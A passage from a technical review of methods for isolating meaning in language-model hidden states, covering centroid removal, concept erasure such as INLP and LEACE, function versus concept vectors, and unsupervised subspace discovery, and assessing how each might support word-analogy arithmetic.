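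The arithmetic can also miss the right word even when the offsets cluster tightly. Suppose a projection keeps a single direction, along which every country is at 0 and every capital is at 1. All the offsets are then identical, so the variance within the relation is zero, but Vienna and Bern project to the same point. J(w) does not reward keeping them apart. A nearest-word test on held-out pairs would detect this problem, which a plot of the offsets would not show.

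### Subtracting the projection onto a centroid

LDA needs labels for what to keep. If the labels instead describe what to remove, a simpler method is to average the hidden states of examples that share the unwanted property. This average, or centroid, keeps what the examples have in common. If the rest of each state is independent across n examples, averaging reduces its squared size by a factor of n.

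Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, used centroids to separate grammar from meaning in DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. They worked with whole sentences, and built two centroids for each one:

- The syntax centroid is the average over other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. For example, "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" has the same sequence as "A clever fox hid behind a bush".
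- The meaning centroid is the average over translations of the sentence into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish.

The data consisted of 2,098 English sentences of six to ten words, in 96 part-of-speech patterns with at least five sentences each. Chatbots wrote the sentences, paraphrases and translations, and people checked samples. Neither of a sentence's centroids included the sentence itself, and its meaning centroid also left out its English paraphrase.

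To remove a centroid S from a sentence's vector x, Acevedo and colleagues subtracted the projection of x onto S:

x − (x · S / |S|²) S

The result is perpendicular to S. Subtracting S itself would be a mistake if x contained little of it. For example, let x = (3, 0, 0), its paraphrase p = (0, 3, 0), and S = (0, 0, 5). Neither x nor p has any component along S, so subtracting the projections changes nothing, and the cosine between x and p stays at 0. Subtracting S from both gives (3, 0, −5) and (0, 3, −5), which have a cosine of 0.74. Acevedo and colleagues found the same kind of false similarity when they subtracted a whole Spanish translation from two English paraphrases.

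They tested the effect in two ways. For syntax, they trained a linear classifier to predict which of the 96 part-of-speech patterns a sentence had. For meaning, they compared each sentence with all the paraphrases by cosine similarity and counted how often its own paraphrase was among the top three. The table lists the best score in any layer, with syntax accuracy first and paraphrase recall second. They repeated the tests on two smaller models.

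| Removed from the sentence | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2-7b | Gemma3-12b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.82, 0.91 | 0.86, 0.55 |
| Its meaning centroid | 0.85, 0.66 | 0.82, 0.66 | 0.86, 0.42 |
| Its syntax centroid | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.01, 0.92 | 0.01, 0.64 |
| A random meaning centroid | 0.85, 0.83 | 0.82, 0.88 | 0.85, 0.53 |
| A random syntax centroid | 0.81, 0.85 | 0.79, 0.90 | 0.78, 0.54 |

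In all three models, removing a sentence's own meaning lowered recall and left syntax accuracy unchanged, while removing its own syntax sharply reduced syntax accuracy and didn't lower recall. Removing random centroids had small effects, so the large effects depend on which direction is removed.

Still, recall of 0.66 is far above the roughly 0.002 expected by chance from three guesses among about 1,600 paraphrases. Much of what links a sentence to its paraphrase must therefore lie outside the meaning centroid. Some of it may be English wording, because a sentence and its paraphrase can share words that none of the translations contain.

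Syntax accuracy dropped to 0.10 with a classifier that Acevedo and colleagues trained on intact sentences and didn't retrain after the removal. A new classifier might have done better. Each sentence's state is now exactly perpendicular to its own pattern's centroid and generally not to the other 95, so someone with the list of centroids could still recover the pattern by looking for a dot product of zero. The experiment shows that the centroid holds the part of the state that the original classifier relied on.

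### Why two measures of meaning disagree

Removing syntax raised paraphrase recall in DeepSeek-V3 from 0.85 to 0.90. Yet on another measure of meaning, the same removal made things worse, especially in the central layers. This measure compares neighbourhoods. For each sentence, Acevedo and colleagues found its nearest neighbour among the other original sentences, then checked how highly the neighbour's paraphrase ranked among the neighbours of the sentence's own paraphrase. They did the same in the other direction and combined the ranks:

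similarity = 1 − (sum of all the ranks) / N²

where N is the number of sentences. If the two sets of neighbourhoods are unrelated, the average rank is about N/2. There are 2N ranks, so they add up to about N² and the similarity is 0. If the nearest neighbours always match, the similarity is close to 1.

The recall test compares a sentence directly with its paraphrase. The paraphrase usually has a different structure, so the sentence's syntax interferes with the comparison. In a made-up example with two coordinates for meaning and two for syntax, let the sentence be (1, 0, 1, 0), its paraphrase (1, 0, 0, 1), and an unrelated sentence with the same syntax (0, 1, 1, 0). The sentence has a cosine of 0.5 with both. Removing the sentence's syntax gives (1, 0, 0, 0), which has a cosine of 0.71 with the paraphrase and 0 with the unrelated sentence.

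The neighbourhood measure tests whether sentences that are close to each other have paraphrases that are also close to each other. It never compares a sentence with its own paraphrase, and anything that affects both sets of distances can contribute to the result. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that removing syntax also removes information that matters to meaning, such as where each noun stands in relation to the verb. Losing this information could change which sentences are neighbours while leaving each one close enough to its paraphrase to pass the recall test.

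The drop in similarity could also come from how the chatbot paraphrases. It may paraphrase sentences with the same structure in the same way, for instance by turning them all into passives. Their paraphrases would then share a structure too, so two sentences could be neighbours in both sets because of grammar alone. In that case, removing the syntax from the originals would lower the similarity without any loss of meaning. The random-centroid control doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so the drop isn't clear evidence that syntax and meaning are entangled.

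In that control, removing a random syntax centroid had a particularly strong effect on syntactic similarity in the middle layers when Acevedo and colleagues represented each sentence by joining its last six tokens' states end to end. This raises a question about the syntax results, and they leave the reason for the effect to future work.

### What centroids leave behind

After the overall average is subtracted, the two centroids together account for at most about 40% of the squared length of the sentence vectors in DeepSeek-V3's central layers. The other 60% or more could contain word-level detail, position, or parts of syntax and meaning that an average doesn't capture. Acevedo and colleagues think their linear method probably misses some syntax and meaning. Any word-specific content in the remainder would still interfere with word arithmetic.

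Applying the method to analogies would also require using a single projection for all the words. Acevedo and colleagues remove from each sentence a direction that depends on its label. If we did this to Athens, Greece and China, the three words would go through three different projections, and a − b + b' would no longer equal a projection of the original sum. The arithmetic could then pick up differences that the projections introduced.

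### Erasing a property with one projection

Concept erasure methods build a single projection of this kind. Researchers developed many of them to remove gender or race from the vectors that a classifier uses, but they can also remove tense or part of speech. They usually aim for linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can use the transformed vectors to predict the property better than a classifier that ignores them.

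Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows for a property with two values:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property. It has a weight vector w, and it sees a hidden state x only through the dot product w · x.
2. Project every vector onto the space perpendicular to w, so that w · x is 0 and the classifier is useless.
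3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeat, until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

They used INLP to remove gender from GloVe word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds of INLP, which learns its directions from data, lowered accuracy to 54.4%, but removing ten directions chosen by hand, such as woman − man and she − he, lowered it only to 80.7%.

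Removing gender also improved the vectors on one test, SimLex-999, a list of word pairs that people rated for similarity. The correlation between the vectors' similarities and these ratings rose from 0.373 to 0.489. This is encouraging for word arithmetic because it shows that erasing a property can make distances fit meaning better. But Ravfogel and colleagues don't show whether the gain came from removing gender or from removing other unwanted content that happened to lie in the same directions.

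INLP can remove many more directions than necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, which removes the difference between the two class averages, gives comparable protection against linear classifiers. This projection also disturbed the rest of the space less than INLP did, as measured by changes in the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words.

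*LEACE* (2023) gives the reason by proving that a set of vectors is linearly guarded if and only if every class has the same average vector. Equal averages are sufficient because, with a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class average. If all the classes have the same average, the classifier's total loss is therefore at least what it would be if every vector got the prediction made at that average.

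For a property with two values, removing the direction that joins the two averages is enough. INLP instead removes the direction of the classifier's weight vector, which can be different. Suppose the averages differ by (3, 1), but the first coordinate is so noisy that the classifier puts almost all its weight on the second. Projecting out the second coordinate leaves a difference of (3, 0), so INLP needs another round.

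### How LEACE chooses its projection

Many projections make the class averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, picks the one that changes the vectors least on average. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

where μ is the average of all the vectors and W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the space so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions that covary with the property in the whitened space, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. LEACE therefore finds the part of x that is linearly related to the property and subtracts it.

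The resulting projection is usually oblique rather than orthogonal. Suppose that vectors have two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, that the coordinates have a correlation of 0.8, and that the class averages differ only in the first. An orthogonal projection sets the first coordinate to 0, a mean squared change of 1. LEACE replaces it with its best linear estimate from the second coordinate, which is 0.8 times that coordinate. This estimate has the same average in both classes because the second coordinate does, and the mean squared change is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36.

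To remove information about 18 part-of-speech labels from a layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, LEACE reduced the dimension by 17. INLP reduced it by 360 over 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still predict the labels better than always guessing the most common one.

LEACE's small edits also made it possible to erase part-of-speech information at every layer of a model. In LLaMA-7B, an earlier model from Meta, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. So the model uses grammatical information to predict text, even though that information could interfere with an analogy about capitals. Spectral attribute removal, which makes the class averages equal without adjusting for correlations, raised the error to 3.24, higher than the 2.90 that predicting tokens from their frequency alone would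 give.

### What linear erasure guarantees

Linear guardedness does not prevent nonlinear classifiers from recovering the removed content. After Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from the GloVe vectors, a small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered it with 85.0% accuracy. The guarantee is also exact only for the vectors used to fit the projection, because new words will have slightly different class averages.

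The restriction to linear classifiers matters for word arithmetic because finding the nearest word depends on distances. Suppose half the words ending in s are at −1 along one direction and half are at +1, while all other words are at 0. The words ending in s and the other words both average 0, so the words are already linearly guarded and LEACE would change nothing. But the direction still affects distances between words and can make the wrong word nearest.

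Ravfogel and colleagues found a related problem when they compared the original gender association of profession words with the share of each word's 100 nearest neighbours that had originally leaned towards one gender. The correlation was 0.852 before INLP and still 0.734 afterwards. Some of the remaining correlation may be legitimate, since "chemist" should be close to other scientific professions whatever their gender associations. But the result shows that much of a word's neighbourhood can survive after a property that helped to shape it is erased.

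Erasure is also better suited to properties with few values, because removing a property with k values can require removing up to k − 1 dimensions. Singular versus plural requires one, and the last letter of an English word requires at most 25. Treating each complete spelling as a class doesn't work, because nearly every word has its own spelling, and making the averages of one-word classes equal moves all the words to the same point. A researcher therefore has to erase a coarser property, such as the last letter, and accept that the rest of the spelling information will remain.

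In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai and Ravfogel (2026) try to go beyond linear classifiers with a conditional autoencoder, a network that compresses a vector and rebuilds it with the unwanted property supplied separately. They report that it balances removing a property and keeping useful information better than competing methods. Its use for analogies is less clear, because a nonlinear transformation doesn't generally preserve sums and differences, so it could break an existing parallelogram or create a new one.

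### When wanted and unwanted directions overlap

All these methods have difficulty when the content to remove is correlated with the content to keep. In the earlier example, the directions for "ends in s" and "plural" had a cosine of 0.6. If u and w are unit vectors along these two directions, then

w = 0.6 u + 0.8 v

where v is a unit vector perpendicular to u. Projecting out u leaves 0.8 v, which has 64% of the squared length of w. In general, removing one direction leaves a share of 1 − cos²:

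| Cosine between the directions | Squared length left |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% |
| 0.3 | 91% |
| 0.6 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 19% |

Removing a direction that overlaps slightly with wanted content removes very little of that content, but the losses add up when a method removes many perpendicular directions. BERT's states have 768 dimensions, so an orthogonal projection that removes 360 of them leaves a randomly chosen direction with about 53% of its squared length. Removing 17 leaves about 98%.

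The loss is worthwhile only if enough interference is removed with it. In the earlier noise model, the right answer is closer to the query than the operand b' is if D² > 2N, where D is the length of the offset in meaning and N is the total variance of the word-specific noise. Suppose that D² is 100, N is 60, and the whole offset lies along w, which has a cosine of 0.6 with u. The arithmetic fails, because 100 is less than 120. If u carries half of the noise, projecting it out reduces D² to 64 and N to 30, and the arithmetic succeeds, because 64 is more than 60. If u carries only a quarter of the noise, N falls only to 45, so the arithmetic still fails and the ratio of D² to 2N drops from 0.83 to 0.71. At this cosine, removing u helps only if it carries more than 36% of the noise.

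Ravfogel and colleagues found that removal can reduce accuracy much more when there is such a correlation. They removed an author's dialect, a proxy for race, from the vectors a classifier used to judge whether a tweet was positive. When half of the positive tweets were in African American English, accuracy fell only from 0.76 to 0.75. When 80% were, it fell from 0.84 to 0.67. The original classifier probably reached 0.84 partly by using dialect as a clue to sentiment, but 0.67 is also well below the 0.75 in the balanced case.

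### Protecting the wanted direction

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose a projection that protects the wanted content explicitly. Their method, SPLICE (later papers call it SPLINCE), needs labels for both properties. It looks for the smallest edit P that satisfies two conditions:

- P Σ_xz = 0, where Σ_xz is the covariance between the vectors and the unwanted property. This gives linear guardedness.
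- P Σ_xy = Σ_xy, where Σ_xy is the covariance between the vectors and the wanted property. This leaves the wanted covariance exactly as it was.

In the example with u and w, a projection of this kind sends u to 0 and leaves w unchanged. To do this, it sends v to w/0.8, which has a length of 1.25. Anything else along v, including noise, gets longer by the same factor. The method can't work if the two properties covary with the same directions, because no matrix can both erase a direction and keep it.

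Holstege and colleagues prove that the extra condition makes no difference in some uses. If two projections remove the same directions, a linear classifier retrained without regularization on either output makes the same predictions, and neither projection preserves more linear information than the other.

Word arithmetic, however, involves no retraining and compares distances directly in the projected space, so the length of each direction matters. If most of the noise lies outside the plane of u and w, restoring the plural direction to its full length makes the offset larger relative to the noise, which could help with analogies. Holstege and colleagues tested only classification, language modelling and images, so this benefit remains a prediction.

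*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a conflict that no linear method can avoid. Suppose we want to remove "ends in s" but keep plurality. We could require guardedness over all words, so that words ending in s have the same average vector as all the others. Or we could require it within each group, so that plurals ending in s, such as "cows", have the same average as other plurals, such as "mice", and likewise for singulars such as "bus" and "dog". The paper proves that the two requirements can't both hold if the properties are associated and the vectors still carry any linear information about plurality.

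The reason is simple. If the ending makes no difference to the averages within each group, then all plurals have one average, m₁, and all singulars another, m₀, whatever their ending. Let p₁ be the share of plurals among words ending in s, and p₀ the share among other words. Then

average of words ending in s − average of other words = (p₁ − p₀)(m₁ − m₀)

Guardedness over all words requires this to be zero. Since p₁ and p₀ differ, m₁ and m₀ must be equal, so no linear classifier can use the vectors to tell plurals from singulars.

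He and colleagues tested this on images by applying LEACE to the vectors of four vision models for 85 pairs of facial attributes. In all four models, the removed attribute remained detectable within groups that shared the other attribute. They introduced TC-LEACE, a version that makes the averages equal within each group instead of overall. On chest X-rays, they tried to hide whether a patient had a chest tube while keeping the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. With TC-LEACE, a linear classifier regained most of the diagnostic accuracy it had lost with LEACE, and the tube was about as hard to detect within each diagnosis as with LEACE.

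For an analogy such as cow − cows + dogs = dog, erasure within groups seems the better choice. It would compare plurals such as "cows" and "mice" to isolate the effect of the final s, while preserving the difference between singular and plural. But estimating the averages requires enough plurals that don't end in s. English has few of these, and many are common words for people, animals or parts of the body, so the estimated direction for "ends in s" could also include some meaning.

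## Finding subspaces by invariance or without labels

Linear discriminant analysis and concept erasure need a label for every property they keep or remove, and nobody has a complete list of what interferes with meaning. An alternative is to change a text's wording, format or language while keeping its meaning, and look for the parts of the model's activations that stay the same. For example, a question about the opposite of "hot" can be open-ended, multiple-choice or in French. Any part that represents "opposite" itself should be similar in all three versions.

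### Function vectors

Function vectors are a natural candidate for such a representation. A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", it continues with "dirty". Todd et al. (2024) found that a small set of attention heads carries much of the information about which task to perform. Researchers find these heads with activation patching. They corrupt the examples in a prompt so that the word pairs share no consistent relation, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →". They then replace one head's output with its average over intact prompts and measure how much the probability of "dirty" rises.

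The average rise is the head's causal effect. Summing the outputs of the heads with the largest effects gives a function vector. Adding this vector to a hidden state can make the model perform the task.

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether a function vector represents a relation regardless of format or only in one particular format. They used seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, translations, categories (apple and fruit), causes (rain and wet), past tenses and plurals. Each relation appeared in open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They ran 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in total, on two Llama 3.1 models (8 and 70 billion parameters) and two Qwen 2.5 models (7 and 72 billion).

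In Llama 3.1 70B, a relation's function vector from open-ended prompts was nearly perpendicular to its function vector from multiple-choice prompts. Function vectors from prompts of the same format had an average cosine of 0.90, even across all seven relations. If each of those vectors is the sum of a shared part and an unrelated individual part, the shared part makes up about 90% of its squared length, so most of a function vector seems to reflect the format of the prompt.

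Opiełka and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice prompts that ask for the word itself instead of a letter, and the function vectors still clustered by format. Letter answers therefore don't fully explain the gap.

### Representational similarity analysis

To find heads that ignore format, Opiełka and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. It works as follows for a single head:

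1. Save the head's output at the last token of all 1,050 prompts.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every two outputs, which gives 550,725 pairs.
3. Label each pair 1 if the two prompts use the same relation and 0 if they don't, whatever their formats.
4. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between the cosines and the labels. This compares the order of the values and ignores their size.

For example, suppose antonyms and synonyms each appear in an open-ended and a multiple-choice prompt. The four prompts form six pairs, two of which share a relation. A head scores 1 if its outputs have a cosine of 0.9 for those two pairs and 0.2 for the other four. It scores −0.5 if the cosine is 0.9 for the two pairs that share a format and 0.2 for the rest.

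In the full experiment, the score can't reach 1 because the cosines take many values and the labels take only two. Even if every pair with the same relation had a higher cosine than every other pair, the score would be about 0.6.

A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads. These aren't the concept induction heads used for the concept lens, which Feucht and colleagues selected for their effect on copying. In all four models, concept vectors reflected the relation more and the format less than function vectors did. Format still affected them, though. In Llama 3.1 70B, concept vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine of 0.55.

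A head could also get a high score without representing a relation. Past-tense prompts contain verbs and plural prompts contain nouns in every format, so a head that only detects part of speech would represent prompts with the same relation similarly. The method finds whatever stays constant across the changes a researcher makes, which here included part of speech.

### Different heads for invariance and causal effect

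The heads with the highest similarity scores were mostly not the ones with the largest causal effects. The table gives the number of heads in both rankings, and the last column gives the number that two random lists of 100 heads would share.

| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Top 100 by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 12 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
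| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 2 |

Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the two sets are largely distinct, which is true of the strongest heads. But the longer lists share three to seven times as many heads as expected by chance, so the two properties are related.

Patching within one format might favour heads tied to that format, so Opiełka and colleagues also patched head outputs from one format into another in Llama 3.1 70B. In each of the six combinations, the five heads with the largest effects included one to four function-vector heads but none of the top five concept-vector heads. Patching from open-ended into multiple-choice prompts was a weak test, because it never raised the right answer's probability by more than 0.02.

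### Steering with the two kinds of vector

Opiełka and colleagues then added each kind of vector to the model's hidden state to see how it changed the answer. Their prompts mixed three examples of one relation with two of English–French translation, and ended with a word to complete. Without an added vector, Llama 3.1 70B completed "salty" with the first token of the French "salé" with a probability of 49%, and with "sweet" with a probability of 2%. The table lists the tokens whose probability rose most when the researchers added an antonym vector, with the gain in percentage points.

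| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The French function vector produced "su" and "dou", the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", which both mean "sweet", so it gave the antonym in French. The multiple-choice function vector produced the bracket that comes before an answer letter. The concept vector led to "sweet" every time.

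Across the other relations, function vectors usually had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects. The antonym results may overstate how well both methods work, because Opiełka and colleagues used antonym prompts to choose the number of heads and the strength of the added vector.

Concept vectors had little effect on prompts without examples. They seem to strengthen a task the prompt already suggests, whereas function vectors can start one. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept-vector heads may detect the task while function-vector heads carry it out, or that concept-vector heads may belong to a backup circuit. Their experiments don't show which explanation is right.

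For word arithmetic, the main lesson is that a causal test can select heads whose output mostly encodes format, while an invariance test can select heads that have little effect on the model's output. Both vectors are taken from the end of a prompt full of examples, so neither is a filter for single words.

### Splitting the whole space without labels

Finding subspaces by invariance still requires someone to decide which changes preserve meaning. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) introduces neighbor distance minimization, which avoids that decision by using only a large collection of hidden states.

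The idea starts from features that exclude each other. If the previous token is "the", it can't also be "under". A model can store such alternatives in overlapping directions without interference, because only one is present at a time. But the previous token and the topic of the text can occur in any combination, so they interfere less if the model stores them in perpendicular subspaces. Within the subspace for the previous token, a state should therefore be close to other states with the same previous token.

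The method looks for a rotation R of the whole space that makes these neighbours as close as possible. After the rotation, it cuts the list of coordinates into blocks, and each block is a subspace. It minimizes

loss = (1/N) Σₙ Σₛ dₛ(n)

where N is the number of states and dₛ(n) is the distance, measured only in subspace s, from state n to its nearest neighbour.

For example, suppose one property sets a state's first coordinate to −1 or +1, and another property sets its second. The four possible states are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). If each axis is a subspace, every state shares its position on each axis with another state, so the loss is 0. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the states lie at 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 along each new axis. Two of the four then have their nearest neighbour 1.41 away on each axis, and the loss is 1.41. Minimizing the loss therefore recovers the original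 axes.

Huang and Hahn also justify the method with information theory. The total correlation of a set of subspaces measures how much they depend on one another:

total correlation = (sum of the entropies of the subspaces) − (entropy of the whole space)

A rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole space, and nearest-neighbour distances within each subspace estimate that subspace's entropy. Shrinking those distances therefore makes the subspaces more independent. This is only a heuristic, because the standard estimate uses the logarithm of the distance, and Huang and Hahn left out the logarithm after finding that it didn't help.

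The loss doesn't determine how many subspaces there should be, so the algorithm finds that separately:

1. Divide the space into many small subspaces of equal size, with at least 32 dimensions each in the language-model experiments.
2. Train the rotation for a while.
3. Estimate the mutual information between every two subspaces, which is how much one reveals about the other, and divide it by their combined number of dimensions.
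4. Merge pairs that score above a threshold, then continue training.
5. Stop when no pair is above the threshold.

The first test of the algorithm used a small artificial network that stores 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, and no two features from the same group were ever active together. The algorithm recovered the two groups almost perfectly. With 400 features in four groups, it sometimes got stuck and left a subspace that mixed features from different groups.

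### Tests on GPT-2 Small

Nobody knows the true subspaces of a real language model, so Huang and Hahn used two tasks for which other researchers had already traced GPT-2 Small's computation in detail. In one, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". In the other, it completes a phrase like "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. The earlier research had shown where the model holds certain intermediate information, such as the name of the person giving the drink.

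Huang and Hahn replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with those from an input where that information was different, and measured the change in the output. They calculated the Gini coefficient of the effects, which is 0 if all the subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if a single subspace accounts for nearly all of it. They counted anything above 0.6 as satisfactory.

| Information | Neighbour distance | Clustered autoencoder features | PCA (better of two versions) | Random rotation |
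|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token, layer 4 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Position of the giver's name, layer 6 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Position of the giver's name, layer 8 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| The giver's name, layer 8 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Last two digits of the year, layer 9 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Average, including adjusted scores | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

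The average in the last row also includes scores adjusted for the size and variance of each subspace. Neighbour distance did best overall, but its lead over clustering sparse autoencoder features depends on those adjustments. On the unadjusted scores, clustering clearly won two of the five tests, including the only test of which name the model is tracking.

The comparison also favours neighbour distance in two ways. Huang and Hahn report the settings that scored best on these tests, and they restricted the other methods to the subspace sizes that neighbour distance had found. The method seems to beat PCA and random rotations, but its advantage over clustering is less certain.

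### How to tell what a subspace represents

The algorithm returns subspaces without labels, so Huang and Hahn interpreted them by searching for similar states. They collected about a million hidden states from GPT-2 Small, projected one state into a subspace, and listed the texts whose projected states had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 with it. They took whatever those texts had in common to be what the subspace encodes.

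For one occurrence of the token "a" after layer 4, four subspaces gave four different lists:

- In one, the current token was always "a".
- In another, the current tokens varied but "under" came just before.
- In another, the tokens all stood near position 118.
- In another, the texts were all about licences or permission.

Each of these subspaces kept its role when the search was repeated for other tokens. This is the clearest demonstration that an algorithm can separate a word's position and surrounding context from the word itself without labels.

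The names given to the subspaces are less certain than the lists of examples, because a person has to read the examples and decide what they share, and they may share several things. For instance, texts about licences may also have a legal style. The search can only find similarities that occur in its pool of 4,000 sequences, half of which Huang and Hahn built from the two GPT-2 tasks. They also note that the role of some subspaces changes with the input and that some small subspaces have no clear interpretation.

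They ran a different test on two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. A prompt claims that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then asks for his prize. The model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from its training. Qwen normally copied the answer about 60% of the time. Replacing the contents of one 256-dimensional subspace with those from a prompt about an invented person raised this to 100%, which suggests that the subspace carries recalled facts. Replacing the same subspace had no effect in a test that interfered only with copying, while replacing a separate 64-dimensional subspace affected copying but not recall.

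This supports the claim that the subspaces have distinct functions, although patching can also produce effects through pathways the model doesn't normally use. Huang and Hahn add that they have nothing to check the result against, because nobody has traced the full mechanism in these models.

### A subspace shared by many layers

Two ICML 2026 papers look for subspaces in the hidden states of models doing in-context learning. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for structure that stays the same from layer to layer. In its main task, a reverse dictionary, the prompt contains pairs such as "dried grape ⇒ raisin", then a new description, and the model has to name the object. With 24 examples, Llama 3.1 70B gave the right word 88% of the time.

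They took the hidden state at the final arrow for each concept, in a set of 1,854 everyday objects. They then used generalized canonical correlation analysis, which finds a matrix W for each layer so that the projected states agree as closely as possible across layers:

minimize Σ |G − X W|², summed over layers 38 to 79

X holds one layer's states, with one row per concept, and G is a table of shared coordinates that all the layers' states are fitted to. The columns of G must be perpendicular and have length 1, which rules out the useless solution where everything is zero.

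To choose the number of dimensions, Xu and colleagues shuffled the concepts separately in each layer 500 times and kept only the dimensions on which the real layers agreed better than the shuffled ones. This left about 1,180 of the model's 8,192 dimensions. They then ran four tests with 24 examples in the prompt:

- **Restoration.** They corrupted part of a prompt and replaced the subspace's contents with those from the intact prompt. This recovered up to 91% of the lost log-probability of the right word when they had corrupted the example descriptions, 88% for the example words, and 98% for the final description.
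- **Ablation.** Removing the subspace lowered the log-probability by more than 1 in the worst layers. With natural logarithms, this cuts the probability to about a third or less, so the model must have other routes to the answer.
- **Isolation.** Keeping only the subspace left performance almost unchanged, except in the last layers.
- **Transfer.** They took the difference between two concepts under one set of examples and added it to a state under another set, which moved the model's answer towards the intended concept.

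Transfer is the closest of these to word arithmetic. If a and b are the states for two concepts with one set of examples, and b' is the state for the second concept with another set, the edited state is

b' + Q(a − b)

where Q represents projecting the difference into the first subspace, rotating it to match the second, and returning it to the full space. They fitted the rotation on some concepts and tested it on others. At layer 44, the log-probability of the intended word rose by 17.1 relative to the original word, an enormous change. However, the score compares only those two words, so it doesn't show that the intended word became the model's top answer. The same two concepts also appear on both sides, so the test shows that a difference survives a change of context. An analogy requires it to carry over to different words.

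Xu and colleagues' subspace did far better than random subspaces of the same dimension, but a control with the same variance would be fairer. A random 1,180-dimensional subspace contains only about 14% of a typical state's squared length, while Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours directions with high variance. Also, 1,854 states can differ from one another in at most 1,853 dimensions, so the subspace has at least 64% as many dimensions as the states vary in. Isolating it was therefore likely to preserve much of the information, whatever the subspace represents.

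The problem is reversed in small models:

| Model | Hidden-state dimensions | Subspace dimensions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 1,180 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,120 | 1,221 | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 1,250 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3,584 | 1,292 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,048 | 1,537 | 75% |

In Qwen2.5 3B, random subspaces often matched or beat the one that Xu and colleagues had found. A random subspace with three-quarters of the dimensions retains about three-quarters of everything in the state, so a control that large would do well in any model. Xu and colleagues take the result as a sign that small models rely less on a distinct conceptual subspace, but we can't tell from it how much of the difference comes from model size.

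### Predicting the answer from the question

The other ICML paper tests a simpler idea. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, propose that, in some subspace, an answer's hidden state is a linear combination of the states for the question word and the separator:

answer = α × question + β × separator + γ

They tested six models with up to 32 billion parameters on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and English–French translation. For each task, they used PCA to reduce the states of all tokens in 200 prompts to 30 directions. They then fitted the equation separately for each direction and layer on 1,000 solved examples, and measured the fit with R², the share of variation in the answers that the equation explains.

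The three best R² values averaged between 0.65 and 0.99, and above 0.8 in nearly every case. With shuffled answers, the three best averaged 0.02 or less, so picking the best directions by luck can't explain the fit.

It is less clear that the fit reflects meaning. An answer always comes a few tokens after its question, so a direction that tracks a token's position in the prompt would fit almost perfectly on any task. Shuffling the answers would destroy that fit too. In GPT-NeoX-20B, the values were between 0.96 and 0.99 for all six tasks, as we would expect if the fit came from something the prompts share. In the directions with the best fit, tokens also formed separate clusters according to their role in the prompt (question, separator or answer).

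Lee and Vijayan ran a second control that replaced each answer with a neutral token from the same prompt, such as a line break, and R² fell below 0.1. If they drew these tokens from anywhere in the prompt, the control also removed the link with position. Using the line break immediately after each answer would be a better test.

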